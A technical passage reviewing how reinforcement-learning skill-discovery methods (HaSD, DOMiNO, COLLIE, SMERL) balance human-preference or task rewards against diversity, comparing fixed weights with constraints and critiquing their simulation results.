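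The constraint "alignment at least 0.5" excludes C, and B has more variety than A, so the constraint selects B. Constraints can be abrupt too, since raising the limit to 0.7 leaves only A and removes all the variety. But the person who sets the limit knows the minimum alignment in advance, whereas someone who sets w = 0.45 has to train the agent to find out that its alignment is 0.

### Limits on an average and limits on each skill

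Suppose the agent uses A's skills in 60% of episodes and C's in 40%. If both scores are averages over episodes, the mixture scores 0.6 on alignment and 0.4 on diversity, which makes it as aligned as B and more diverse. If diversity is measured by mutual information, the mixture's diversity is at least 0.4, because pooling two sets of skills never brings mutual information below their weighted average. The mixture meets a minimum of 0.5 on average alignment, but in the 40% of episodes that use C's skills, alignment is 0, far below that minimum.

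Mixing also changes which points a weighted sum can select. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the rewards are fixed and policies can choose actions at random, the attainable averages form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. Every point on the Pareto front is then optimal for some weight, contrary to what many researchers had believed. A point like B would no longer be on the front, because a mixture dominates it.

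In practice this helps less than it seems to, because almost every weight still selects a corner of the shape, as Lu and colleagues point out. At the exact weight where an edge is optimal, all points on it score equally, so at w = 0.5 training could return A, C or any mixture of them. To fix this, they add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as entropy, to the reward. If the choice between A and C earns a bonus of 0.1 times its entropy, the agent picks A 50% of the time at w = 0.5, 60% at w = 0.52 and 88% at w = 0.6, so the choice changes steeply but continuously with w instead of jumping from C to A. The theorem doesn't cover skill discovery directly, because a skill's diversity reward changes with what the other skills do.

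Averages can also hide differences between situations. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example in which an agent starts each episode in a left or a right state and must keep the average of a second score at 0 or above. In the left state, moving right adds 1 to the main reward but takes 1 from the second score. In the right state, every action adds 1 to both. The best policy moves right from the left state two-thirds of the time if 60% of episodes start there, but only a quarter of the time if 80% do. The left state is the same in both cases, but more starts in the right state offset more of the points lost in the left. In the same way, an average limit on falls would let a robot fall more often on hard ground if it usually starts on easy ground.

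With a single reward, some policy is best from every starting point. The example shows that a constrained problem may have no such policy. Shakerinava (2025) reports in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that, more generally, optimal policies under constraints lack many desirable properties that single-reward optimal policies have, and that ranking rewards in strict order of priority preserves those properties. However, a strict ranking with alignment first would select A, which has no variety, over B.

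DOMiNO applies the ratio ρ to each policy separately, with its own multiplier, instead of averaging over skills. Under a limit of 0.5 on each skill, a mixture containing C fails. Cheng and colleagues also give their robot separate limits for reaching the target, moving gently (without large torques or knocks to the body) and style. The diversity reward gains full influence only once a skill meets all three, so arriving precisely can't make up for violent movements. The engineer can also relax the style limit while keeping the other two strict.

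These limits still apply to averages over time. A skill that earns 1 point on 900 steps and nothing on the other 100 meets a ratio of 0.9 exactly, whatever it does in those 100 steps. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a finer control, a multiplier that varies with the state. It limits how far the robot's policy may depart from human corrections, and allows larger departures where the corrections vary more.

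A measure of variety can also hide bad cases. Mutual information compares each skill with the average of the set, so a set that scores well can still contain near-duplicates. Chen and colleagues instead measure each skill's distance from its nearest neighbour, and require the average of these distances to reach δ. Ten skills can meet this requirement even if two are identical, provided the other eight are each 1.25δ from their nearest neighbour.

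### The scalarization fallacy

A multiplier is a weight that training adjusts. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that one can therefore work out the multiplier's optimal value, λ*, and use it as a fixed α.

His smallest example has one state and two actions. Let x be the probability of the action that people approve of, and suppose that each use of it costs one unit of variety. The agent has to choose it at least half the time, so the best x is 0.5. Written as a cost to minimise, the combined objective is

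x + λ·(0.5 − x)

For λ below 1 the best x is 0, and for λ above 1 it is 1. At the optimal multiplier, λ* = 1, the cost is 0.5 for every x, so the right answer and x = 0, which breaks the limit completely, have the same cost under the fixed reward. More generally, a reinforcement learning problem with one fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained problem may need randomness. A standard algorithm can therefore return a policy that is optimal for the weighted reward but wrong for the constrained problem.

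Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a patrol robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Choosing between the two available options with equal probability solves the problem. Suppose instead that the robot maximises a reward of 1 for each step at the base and λ for each step in either region. If λ is below 1, the robot returns to base after every visit, so it spends only half its time in the regions instead of the required two-thirds. If λ is above 1, it stays in one region and never visits the other. If λ is 1, every policy receives the same reward. Giving the regions different weights only makes the robot neglect one of them.

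With the three skill sets and the same limit of 0.5, the multiplier fails in a worse way, because it can't find B, the correct answer under the constraint. At λ = 1, A and C tie at 0.5 and B scores only 0.4. Adjusting λ during training doesn't help if the agent always switches to the best set for the current value. With η = 0.8 and a start at 0, λ rises to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, then alternates between 0.8 and 1.2, while the agent alternates between A and C. Its alignment averages exactly 0.5 in the long run, but it never selects B.

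Real training changes a policy gradually, which can make the method work in simpler cases. In Szepesvári's simulation of the two-action problem, x settles at 0.5 if the multiplier changes faster than the policy, though slowly and with oscillations that he finds worrying. If the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, x keeps swinging between its extremes. He remarks that nearly all the papers that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower one, and that he hasn't seen a complete analysis of the faster multiplier he recommends.

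Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of this swinging. Their policy takes λ as an input, and λ continues to update after training, while the robot works. They prove that the robot's behaviour over time then meets every limit on average, and that its main reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a step's reward can be from its limit. With η = 0.1 and B = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.05. The guarantee applies to the whole run, not to any single policy within it, so an engineer can't stop the updates and keep the last policy. This suits a patrol, where the robot can spend time in one region and then in the other. It would not stop a robot from rolling, however, because the robot could meet such a limit by alternating between rolling and running.

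A fixed weight can work if it multiplies a yes-or-no penalty instead of a graded score. If a penalty P is subtracted from the score of any skill set whose alignment is below 0.5, A scores 0, B scores 0.3 and C scores 1 − P, so B wins for every P above 0.7. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a related result for limits on accumulated cost. The method penalises episodes that exceed the limit and adds the running cost to the state, so that the policy can take account of how much of the limit it has used. If the penalty is large enough, every optimal policy satisfies the constraint.

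This is compatible with *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, which presents a proof that some natural tasks with several objectives have no equivalent single reward. The proof concerns rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and adding the running cost to the state changes what such a reward can depend on.

### When more variety always means less approval

Sometimes the only way to be different is to do worse. Zahavy and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that this case favours constraints, and report that they often saw it in their experiments. Suppose that the diversity reward is exactly the negative of the task reward. The weighted sum is then

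α·r_align − r_align = (α − 1)·r_align

For any α above 1, the agent maximises the task reward and gains no variety. For any α below 1, it minimises that reward. At α = 1, every behaviour earns 0. No weight gives a moderate result, and a small error in α near 1 can switch the agent from the best policy to the worst.

The solution under a constraint with ρ = 0.9 is a policy that earns 90% of the best reward. This policy adds little variety but still does the task.

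The argument is sound as a comparison of the two optimisation problems but weaker as a comparison of training methods, because training with a multiplier has the same difficulty. The current reward is highest for the worst policy when λ is below 1 and for the best policy when λ is above 1, so training reaches 90% only if the policy changes slowly enough to settle in between. It is also an extreme case for the two objectives to be exact opposites. If some varied behaviours reduce approval slightly and others reduce it a lot, a suitable weight can keep the ones that reduce it slightly.

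### What a constraint requires

Using a constraint means choosing a threshold instead of a weight. DOMiNO's ratio ρ is easy to understand when the reward is a speed or a height, but it makes much less sense for a reward learned from comparisons, because the zero of such a reward is arbitrary. If the best policy has an approval score of 10 and ρ = 0.9, every skill must score at least 9. Adding 100 to all scores raises the threshold to 99, so a skill that originally scored −1 now passes. If the best score is −10, the threshold is −9 and even the best policy fails. With learned approval, someone has to set the threshold another way, for example by watching skills near a candidate threshold and judging whether they are acceptable.

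The agent also needs a reliable measure of whether it meets the limit. The proof by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes unbiased estimates of V, though they give a more technical version for biased estimates. Zahavy and colleagues reported that the first 50 or so steps of each 1,000-step episode in their 2021 experiments were unrepresentative and changed the estimate by about 5%, which is half of the 10% shortfall that ρ = 0.9 allows. A biased approval model matters more, and the multiplier can't correct for the bias because it responds to the same faulty scores.

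At least one policy must meet the limit, and the same proof requires one that meets it by a margin. If every policy falls at least 0.1 short and η is 0.5, λ keeps rising by at least 0.05 per update, and the constraint turns into a weighted sum with a very large weight on alignment. Szepesvári notes that this is easy to check in advance when there is one limit, by maximising the limited reward alone and seeing whether it reaches the threshold. The check becomes computationally hard if policies can't use randomness. DOMiNO includes the easy check in its design, since its first policy maximises only the task reward and provides the estimate of the best value. That policy meets any threshold set as a fraction of its own score, as long as the score is positive.

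The theory of multipliers gives weaker guarantees for diversity than for ordinary rewards, because it works best when the objective has a single peak, and a diversity objective can have several. Suppose an existing skill spends 40% of its time in the left half of a room. A new skill spends a share x of its time there, and its reward is the squared difference between x and 0.4. If training starts at x = 0.3, the reward rises as x falls, so training moves to x = 0, where the reward is 0.16. The best answer is x = 1, where the reward is 0.36. If a constraint requires x to be at least 0.2, training stops at x = 0.2 with a reward of 0.04, although x = 1 also satisfies the constraint.

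Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity objectives in DOMiNO are not convex problems, and they rely on experiments where they lack a proof. Non-convexity is not a reason to prefer fixed weights, since a weighted sum with the same diversity reward has the same local optima. An engineer can measure each finished skill to check whether it meets a limit, but has no comparable way to check whether a more varied set exists.

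### Why a weight means nothing without its units

In the cheetah example, halving the approval scores doubled the break-even weight. Similarly, if diversity runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the jump from C to A moves from α = 1 to α = 100.

The scale of the diversity reward can change even when α is fixed. Going from ten skills to a hundred doubles DIAYN's maximum reward per step from 2.3 to 4.6, while METRA's nominal maximum stays at 1, so an α that works with one method can't simply be reused with the other. The balance between approval and diversity can also shift during training. DIAYN's discriminator starts near chance, where the diversity reward is about zero, and improves as the skills separate. With a fixed α, approval therefore dominates at first and diversity gains influence later.

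Adding a constant to the alignment reward at every step does not change which policy maximises a weighted sum if all episodes have the same length. If a fall ends the episode, a positive constant rewards the robot for staying upright and a negative one rewards it for falling early.

A multiplier adapts to a change in the diversity scale, but adapting can take more training. With diversity measured from 0 to 100, λ has to reach 100 instead of 1. With a shortfall of 0.5 and η = 0.1, raising λ that far from zero takes 2,000 updates instead of 20. The limit is in units of alignment, so anyone who rescales the alignment reward has to rescale the limit too.

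Multiplying the diversity reward by a desirability score stops the overall scale of the diversity rewards from affecting which behaviour is selected. Rolling's reward of 0.9κ is lower than running's 0.6 when κ is below two-thirds, and making both diversity rewards a hundred times larger doesn't change that threshold. The selection does depend on the ratio between the scores of desirable and undesirable states, which someone still has to choose.

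## Simulation experiments: an adjustable weight on learned human preferences

Finding a suitable α usually takes several trials. Hussonnois and colleagues point out that this is laborious when the alignment reward comes from people, because each trial needs a new training run and new human answers. Users may also want different amounts of caution from the same robot. Their 2025 study therefore tests both HaSD with a fixed α and α-HaSD, a variant with an adjustable α.

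### How HaSD trains its skills

HaSD trains a policy to maximise r = α·r_preference + r_diversity, where r_preference is an alignment reward learned from human comparisons and r_diversity is LSD's diversity reward. CDP, an earlier method by the same group, used comparisons only to choose the regions that skills should aim for. HaSD scores every step, so a skill that reaches a good destination by a bad route earns less reward.

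Training starts with α at 0. An untrained agent does little that is coherent, and comparing clips of it would teach the reward model almost nothing. The agent therefore learns from the diversity reward alone for the first 30,000 of a million steps in the simplest task, and for the first 150,000 of five or ten million steps with simulated robots. After that, training repeats a loop:

1. The program draws a skill z, runs an episode with it and stores the result.
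2. At set intervals, it draws random pairs of clips from the stored episodes, asks which clip in each pair is better, and updates the reward model on the answers.
3. It updates φ, so that movement in φ matches z within LSD's distance limit.
4. It updates the policy on the combined reward.

HaSD uses α = 0.2 in every experiment. α-HaSD draws α at the start of each episode from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, with equal probability, and uses the same set of human answers for all five values. In about a fifth of episodes, α is 0 and the learned preference has no weight, so the stored clips keep including behaviour that people would reject. This may help the reward model, though the experiments don't isolate the effect.

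### A room with four hazards

The simplest task is a circular room with four fixed hazardous areas. The agent starts each 75-step episode in the centre, observes only its own coordinates and can move freely in any direction. A formula answered the comparisons in place of a person. It represents a preference for travelling as far as possible from the start while avoiding the hazards, and its score at each step is

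distance from the start + length of the step − 1 if the agent is in a hazard

Hussonnois and colleagues trained each method five times and sampled 2,000 skills to compare. HaSD's skills avoided the hazards, unlike LSD's, and still covered the safe floor well. In α-HaSD, setting α to 0 produced skills much like LSD's. As α rose towards 1, the skills became more aligned but covered less of the room.

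LSD had high coverage but low mean alignment, and HaSD improved alignment while keeping coverage high. SMERL, which switches rewards at a threshold, had slightly better alignment than HaSD but much lower coverage, whether it learned from comparisons or had direct access to the formula. DIAYN and CDP did worse than the other methods. CDP's skills were directed at safe places but reached some of them in ways that violated the preference.

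The α-HaSD skill sets were on or close to the Pareto front, which suggests that one network can perform about as well as separately trained ones. However, only two of the five settings have a direct counterpart, LSD for α = 0 and HaSD for α = 0.2. Nobody trained separate agents at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 to check whether sharing a network reduces performance there. The front also consists only of the best skill sets in this comparison, so the result doesn't rule out better compromises.

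The formula treats all safe directions alike, which doesn't make it obvious why coverage falls as α rises. Part of the loss is the floor inside the hazards, and some of the rest may be safe floor behind them. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports such "dead zones" with a method that scales METRA's diversity reward by a score for each state. The simulated ant left the ground behind four circular holes unexplored, even when a hand-written score marked the holes perfectly. A skill earns the most by going around a hole and then continuing parallel to z, so curving back behind the hole would earn less. Increasing z from two dimensions to four didn't help. LSD's reward has the same form as METRA's, so HaSD probably has the same problem.

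Errors in the reward model could also reduce coverage, because a high α magnifies small mistaken differences in score between equally safe regions.

### The simulated preference also rewards distance

The room is a weaker test of the trade-off than it appears, because both rewards encourage travel. LSD rewards the agent for going far in its own direction, and the formula rewards it for being far from the start. The two rewards differ mainly on the hazards.

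Suppose one skill moves straight outwards at 0.02 units per step. After 75 steps it is 1.5 units from the start. Its distances from the start at each step add up to 57 and its step lengths to 1.5, so it scores 58.5 if it meets no hazard. A second skill moves at the same speed but spends ten steps in a hazard, which lowers its score to 48.5. A third skill stays safe but moves at half the speed and scores only 29.25, while a skill that never leaves the centre scores 0. The formula therefore ranks the skill that crosses the hazard well above the slow, safe one.

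These speeds are invented, but the published plots fit the pattern. In the plot of α-HaSD's skill sets, every setting from α = 0 to α = 1 has a normalised alignment score between 0.86 and 1.00. Skills that ignore the hazards therefore score at most 0.14 below the best. A formula that counted only steps in hazards would probably have separated the settings much more. It would also have given the top score to an agent that never moved, which may be why the experimenters included distance.

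Hussonnois and colleagues also tried two preferences that conflict more sharply with LSD's reward. The first favours travelling far, but only in the north-east of the room, and gives −1 for every step elsewhere. It rules out most of the directions that LSD would normally cover, and the resulting skills covered only the north-east. The second favours L-shaped paths, whereas LSD's reward favours straight lines. It scores successive movements by how close the angle between them is to 90 degrees and gives no credit for distance, which makes it the clearest test of conflict in the study. The agent needed its last three positions as input, because a single position doesn't reveal a turn, and its paths came to look L-shaped. For both preferences, Hussonnois and colleagues show pictures of the skills but don't measure how much variety the agent gave up.

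### Using the skills to reach a goal

To test whether the skills were useful, Hussonnois and colleagues then trained a controller to reach a random goal from a random starting point, with both in safe areas. The controller chose a skill at each step. It earned a reward only at the goal and received no information about the hazards. They had trained the skills for this task from random starting points, so that the controller could use them anywhere in the room. The results below are averages over nine training runs and 1,000 goals.

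| Skills from | Goals reached | Mean hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.01 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.86 |
| SMERL with the formula itself | 75.6% | 9.49 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's skills reduced the cost by 44% compared with LSD's and reached almost as many goals. The one-point difference in success is about the size of the variation between training runs. Since the controller had no information about hazards, the improvement has to come from the skills. A skill's movement depends on where the agent is, so a value of z that moves the agent north across open floor can turn it away near a hazard. This is the best evidence in the study that caution learned during skill discovery carries over to a task whose reward doesn't include it.

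However, the cost didn't fall to zero. A controller that can switch skills at every step can still combine them into a route through a hazard if that route reaches the goal sooner.

Hussonnois and colleagues rank the methods by adding each one's ranks for success and cost. HaSD comes first with 4, ahead of LSD and SMERL with learned preferences, which both have 5. This ranking ignores the size of the differences. An owner who cared mostly about hazards might well choose SMERL with learned preferences, which had little more than half of HaSD's cost but reached 30% fewer goals. Costs are also hard to compare between controllers that succeed on different goals, since the failures may include the goals with the most dangerous routes. Oddly, SMERL had more than twice the cost when it learned from the formula itself, which has none of a reward model's errors, so cost evidently depends on more than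 how accurately a method represents the preference.

### Robots on which LSD itself fails

The next experiments used five robots from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning. The robots are a simple moving point, a car, a racecar, a four-legged robot called Doggo and an ant. They spend 200 steps exploring a square room with four hazards. They can pass through the walls but lose points for doing so. Each robot senses the hazards with simulated lidar, which measures distances to nearby objects.

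The lidar readings disrupted LSD, so the skills it learned were neither varied nor mobile. Hussonnois and colleagues fixed this by removing the readings from φ's input. The policy still used them to steer, but changes in them no longer counted as movement. The method therefore depended on an engineer's judgement about which differences should earn reward, as well as on the human comparisons.

The results for the point and the racecar resembled those in the circular room. LSD covered a lot of ground but had low alignment, HaSD offered a better compromise, and α-HaSD produced a range of compromises. LSD failed to learn useful skills for the car, Doggo and the ant. Its skills covered little ground and so incurred little cost. HaSD uses LSD's reward to explore, and Hussonnois and colleagues say that with these three robots HaSD relied mostly on the alignment reward.

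With these three robots, raising α can increase coverage and alignment at the same time, so α no longer controls a trade-off in the usual sense. At α = 0 the robot has only a diversity reward, which fails to get it moving. Raising α adds a preference for travelling far. A user who lowered α to get more variety might therefore get less.

Robots that barely move can also look safe. Luan and colleagues measured the share of visited cells that were safe. In the ant task with four holes, DIAYN scored 100% but visited only about four cells, all near the starting point. COLLIE scored 90.6% and covered hundreds of times more safe ground.

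The robot experiments provide less evidence about SMERL. Hussonnois and colleagues ran it with learned preferences only on the point robot, to limit computation, and found high alignment with very low coverage. They expect the same result on the other four but didn't test this.

### Pushing a box

The preference increased variety most clearly in the box-pushing task, where the box covered more of the room under HaSD than under LSD. However, the preference directly favours this measure, and the comparison included only these two methods. An agent trained on the preference alone would have shown how much the diversity reward contributed. Without one, the experiment can't rule out that most of the gain came from rewarding the robots for pushing the box. The diversity reward may still have mattered, because the preference gives equal credit for pushing the box in any direction, and something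 has to prevent all the skills from pushing it the same way.

One term in the published formula for this preference adds the distance between the robot and the box, which would reward the robot for staying away from it. The term is probably missing a minus sign, since the robots did learn to push the box.

### How far a user can turn α

Hussonnois and colleagues tested α-HaSD in the circular room with values of α between the five used in training, such as 0.4, and the skills changed as expected. Values outside the training range didn't work. A user who finds the robot too reckless at α = 1 can't make it more cautious by entering 2, because the network wasn't trained on values that high. They would have to retrain it with a wider range.

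The tests at new values of α show only pictures of the skill sets, so they don't establish how smoothly alignment changes between the trained values. The behaviour that maximises a weighted sum can change abruptly at a single α, and training at 0.2 and 0.5 provides no data on where between them such a change would occur.

The reward formula also accepts a negative α, which rewards the agent for what people dislike. Hussonnois and colleagues found that this can produce skills contrary to the preference, and they recommend keeping α positive in applications. The experiment shows that a reward model trained to recognise hazards can also be used to seek them out by changing the sign of α. A limit on the input at run time wouldn't prevent this, since anyone who has the reward model can train a new policy with it.

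### How much feedback the method needs

Most of the experiments placed no limit on the number of comparisons. In the circular room, Hussonnois and colleagues also tested limits of 40, 400 and 1,400. With 40 comparisons, HaSD was only about as aligned as LSD, which uses no comparisons. Low limits harmed SMERL more. It is trained to satisfy the preference before it adds variety, so a poor reward model misdirects its training from the start.

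It isn't clear how many comparisons the unlimited runs used. Hussonnois and colleagues' settings for this room list ten sessions of 128 comparisons, or 1,280 in total, which is fewer than the largest limited budget.

α-HaSD still produced a range of alignment values with small budgets, but its hypervolume fell and varied more between runs. The scale of the effect is hard to judge, because the plotted hypervolumes all lie between 0.86 and 0.98. The setting α = 0 needs no feedback and already scores well on both measures. If the reference point is (0, 0), a single skill set with an alignment of 0.90 and coverage of 0.98 gives a hypervolume of 0.88 without any human input. Differences that matter to a user, such as whether the cautious settings really avoid the hazards, can only affect the small remainder.

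Luan and colleagues argue that reward models trained on little data can be unstable, and their method, COLLIE, doesn't train one. People label single clips as good, neutral or bad, and COLLIE scores a new state by its distance in φ from the labelled ones. With 40 labelled clips, the simulated ant came close to the results of a perfect hand-written score in most tasks. Luan and colleagues cite HaSD but didn't run it, so the two results with 40 labels come from different robots, tasks and measures. COLLIE's simulated labeller called a clip bad if any part of it was in a forbidden area, whereas a HaSD comparison combines hazards with distance, so the preferred clip can be one that crosses a hazard.

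### Comparisons made by people

Only one of the HaSD experiments used human preferences, and the researchers supplied these themselves. They made 1,400 comparisons in an hour, about 2.6 seconds each. They could work this quickly because they compared still pictures of the agent's path instead of videos. A picture can show whether a path crosses a hazard, but not whether a walking robot stumbles or moves violently, so other kinds of preferences may take longer to collect.

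Instead of watching the agent while it trained, the researchers compared clips from earlier α-HaSD runs, trained a reward model on their choices and used this model to label the comparisons in a new run. The hypervolume was similar to that of runs with the formula. Hussonnois and colleagues describe the procedure as noisier than direct feedback, since errors in the first reward model can pass into the second.

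It was also easier in one respect, because the earlier runs had produced a varied collection of clips, including cautious and reckless ones, before anyone had to judge them. People who give feedback during training can only compare what the agent has done so far. The experiment shows that the method can work with judgements from people who know the task well. It doesn't test feedback from outsiders, or whether people would notice a new kind of bad behaviour in time to correct it.

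A later experiment suggests how much a formula's labels can differ from a person's. In the 2026 follow-up by Hussonnois and colleagues, the researchers again served as annotators, but they named the kind of behaviour in each clip instead of comparing two clips. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because the formula rejected paths that ended just outside a target region, while people often accepted them. The resulting skills still looked similar. In a separate test with simulated errors, making 10% of the labels wrong did limited damage, but making more than 50% wrong significantly worsened the untuned skills. These figures all come from the newer method, and HaSD may be more or less sensitive to wrong labels.

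The evidence from COLLIE is somewhat broader because Luan and colleagues used human labellers in one of its ant tasks. Over five runs with 40 labels each, the average score was 361.4, compared with 362.2 with simulated labels. The labellers judged drawings of two-dimensional paths by a written rule about which area was safe, so they had little to disagree about. Neither study tested a preference that reasonable people disagree about.

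### Safe on average

The alignment score in the HaSD plots is a mean over all sampled skills. Suppose 100 of 2,000 skills each spend ten steps in a hazard and the rest are perfect. In the earlier example, where a perfect skill scores 58.5, the mean falls by only 0.5, to 99.1% of the maximum. On the plot, this set would look almost the same as one that never enters a hazard. The pictures of HaSD's skills show that they largely avoid the hazards, but neither the pictures nor the mean shows how many skills enter one or how long the worst of them stays there.

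Other combined scores can hide the same thing. Luan and colleagues add a point for each safe cell that a skill set visits and subtract one for each unsafe cell. In the ant task with four holes, unguided METRA scored 1,179 and COLLIE 1,149, although only 74.7% of METRA's cells were safe, compared with 90.6% of COLLIE's. These averages imply that METRA's skills entered roughly 600 unsafe cells and COLLIE's about 130. METRA's score was still higher because its skills also covered more safe cells. Anyone deciding whether to run such skills on a real machine would need a separate count of unsafe cells.

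### The same α in different tasks

HaSD used α = 0.2 in all its tasks, but this setting is not directly comparable between them because the simulated preferences differ greatly in how they score a step.

| Task | Score for one step |
|---|---|
| Circular room | Distance from start + step length − 1 in a hazard |
| Square room | Distance from start − 100 in a hazard − 10 when passing through a wall |
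| North-east only | Distance from start in the north-east, −1 elsewhere |
| L-shaped paths | 1 − difference between the turning angle and 90 degrees |

One step in a hazard cancels one unit of distance in the circular room and 100 units in the square room. The skill that spent ten steps in a hazard and scored 48.5 would score −943 under the square room's formula, far below the slow, safe skill. An α of 0.2 can therefore mean mild caution in one task and near-total avoidance in the other.

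The reward model learns from the answers to comparisons, not directly from these scores, so its scale depends on how consistent the answers are. Suppose people always choose a safe clip over a hazardous one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is 0.31 when the safe clip scores 1 point higher, 0.13 at 2 points and 0.02 at 4 points. Widening the gap always reduces the loss, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or the network reaches its limits. If people instead choose the hazardous clip 30% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

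With α = 0.2, a gap of 4 adds 0.8 to the reward for a safe clip, and a gap of 0.85 adds 0.17. If crossing the hazard earned 0.5 more in diversity reward, the agent would avoid it in the first case and cross it in the second, even though α is the same and most people prefer the safe clip in both. Replacing a consistent formula with less consistent people could therefore lead the agent to learn riskier skills at the same α, unless the experimenter rescales the learned reward.

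Adding the two rewards may itself be part of the difficulty. Luan and colleagues tested a version of COLLIE that adds its desirability score to the diversity reward instead of multiplying the two. In the ant task with four holes, the net count of safe cells dropped from 1,149 to 354. In a task that allowed only northward movement, it dropped much less, from 1,333 to 1,161. Unlike the product, the sum rewards a robot for standing still in an acceptable place. But the test used only a weight of 1 on the desirability score, so the large drop in the task with the holes may be due only to a poor choice of weight.

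## Simulation experiments: constraints compared with fixed weights

Luan and colleagues tested their weighted sum at only one weight. Evaluating DOMiNO, Zahavy and colleagues tried several settings of each rule for combining the rewards, and kept the simulated robot, the task and the diversity reward the same. They used a task reward as a stand-in for human approval. The simulator computes this reward exactly, so errors in a reward model do not affect the results.

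### How DOMiNO trains a set of policies

DOMiNO trains all its policies at once, in a single network that takes the policy's number as the input z. The first policy is still trained only on the task reward. Every other policy is trained to differ as much as possible from the rest of the set while earning at least a fraction ρ of the first policy's average reward.

The measure of difference starts from a list of features, f, which in these experiments holds the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. Let ψᵢ be the average of f over policy i's recent experience, and let ψⱼ be the average for the policy closest to it. The diversity of the set is half the sum of the squared distances between each policy and its nearest neighbour. Differentiating this measure gives the diversity reward for one step:

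f·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Suppose the only features are the heights of the left and right foot. Policy i averages (0.6, 0.2) and its nearest neighbour averages (0.5, 0.4), so the difference is (0.1, −0.2). A step with the feet at (0.8, 0.1) gets a reward of 0.06, and one with the feet at (0.3, 0.7) gets a reward of −0.11. The policy therefore learns to raise its left foot more and its right foot less, which takes it further from its neighbour.

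Different behaviours can have the same average features. For example, if the features are a leg's angle and velocity, a robot that swings the leg evenly back and forth has the same averages as one that holds it still in the middle. The choice of features therefore determines which kinds of variety the objective rewards, as in DIAYN and LSD.

As in the 2021 method, a sigmoid keeps the weights on the two rewards within bounds, and training starts with equal weights. Each policy after the first has its own multiplier, so if one policy falls below the limit, only its weight on the task reward rises, and the others can go on exploring.

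In the main task, the walker, a simulated two-legged robot, earns reward for standing. With ten policies and ρ = 0.9, it learned to stand on both legs, to stand on either leg with the other lifted forwards or backwards, to spread its legs and to stamp. For a given ρ, the policies earned about the same task reward whatever the size of the set, so the limit worked as intended.

Lowering ρ usually increased variety, but when the walker had to walk instead of stand, some sets at lower ratios were less varied. The most varied set attainable at a ratio of 0.5 must be at least as varied as the best at 0.9, because every set that meets 0.9 also meets 0.5. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the multiplier is responsible for the drop. It lowers the weight on the task reward until each policy only just meets the limit, so at ρ = 0.5 the robot half-walks, and there may be fewer stable ways to half-walk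 than to walk.

### A rule-by-rule comparison

The comparison used ten policies on the standing task, with five training runs per setting. For the fixed weights, Zahavy and colleagues weighted the task reward by w and diversity by 1 − w, and tried eight values of w between 0.1 and 0.9. The resulting sets of policies jumped from high diversity and low task reward to low diversity and high task reward, with no smooth range in between. With the multiplier, the results moved smoothly along the upper edge of the plot of reward against diversity as ρ changed.

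This matches the earlier three-set example, in which no weight selected the middle set. But most of the weights tested were 0.1 apart, so a useful range narrower than 0.1 could lie between two of them.

SMERL and reverse SMERL, which switch rewards at the limit, did better than the fixed weights. SMERL also reached the upper edge with good settings, but many other settings gave worse sets of policies. A value of its weight b that worked for one set size did not carry over to others. With b = 0.5, which worked for ten policies, sets of all the other sizes tested earned a high task reward but had no variety.

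DOMiNO's main advantage over SMERL is therefore that it is easier to tune. Someone still has to choose how fast the multipliers change and how quickly the running averages discount old experience. Zahavy and colleagues changed the second setting considerably for a different two-legged robot. They say explicitly that they aren't claiming DOMiNO beats earlier methods. The version of SMERL in this comparison used DOMiNO's diversity reward instead of SMERL's original one.

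### Why the weighted sum jumps

Part of the fault lies with the diversity reward. Suppose that moving a policy a distance ℓ from its nearest neighbour costs c·ℓ in task reward, and that the greatest possible distance is 2. DOMiNO's measure of diversity grows as ½ℓ², so a plain sum of the two is

½ℓ² − c·ℓ

The curve bends upwards, so its highest point is always at one end. The best distance is 2 when c is below 1 and 0 when c is above 1. A constraint can also produce distances in between. If c = 0.5, a policy that may lose 0.3 of its task reward moves to a distance of 0.6, and one that may lose 0.4 moves to 0.8.

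DOMiNO has a variant that gives the diversity reward a target distance, ℓ₀. It multiplies the reward by

1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³

At half the target distance, a policy receives 87.5% of the original diversity reward. At the target it receives none, and beyond the target the reward becomes negative, which pulls the policies back together. Zahavy and colleagues took the idea from the Van der Waals forces that hold atoms at equal distances in a crystal. With the limit still in place, they could set diversity through ℓ₀ and task reward through ρ almost independently.

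Another experiment kept the target distance but removed the limit and added the two rewards together. The measured distance settled close to the target, at about 0.25 for a target of 0.25. Small targets reduced task reward only slightly. With large targets, only a set of ten policies could reach the target without losing reward, and larger sets performed worse. A plain sum can therefore work if the diversity reward stops growing once the policies differ enough.

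In the simplified example, a target of 1 changes the sum to ½ℓ² − 0.2ℓ⁵ − c·ℓ. At c = 0.2, the best distance is 0.92 instead of 2. It stays between about 0.85 and 1 for every c below 0.32, but above that it still drops straight to 0. The target therefore prevents variety from taking over, but variety can still disappear when c is too large. If the target is too high, using a sum may also reduce task performance to reach it, whereas using a constraint reduces variety instead.

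### SMERL's switch and the order of training

SMERL was originally designed to prepare a robot for changes in its surroundings. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, first train an ordinary agent and treat its highest total reward as the best possible. They then train a set of policies on the task reward, and add b times DIAYN's diversity reward only for episodes whose total is within a tolerance ε of that best score.

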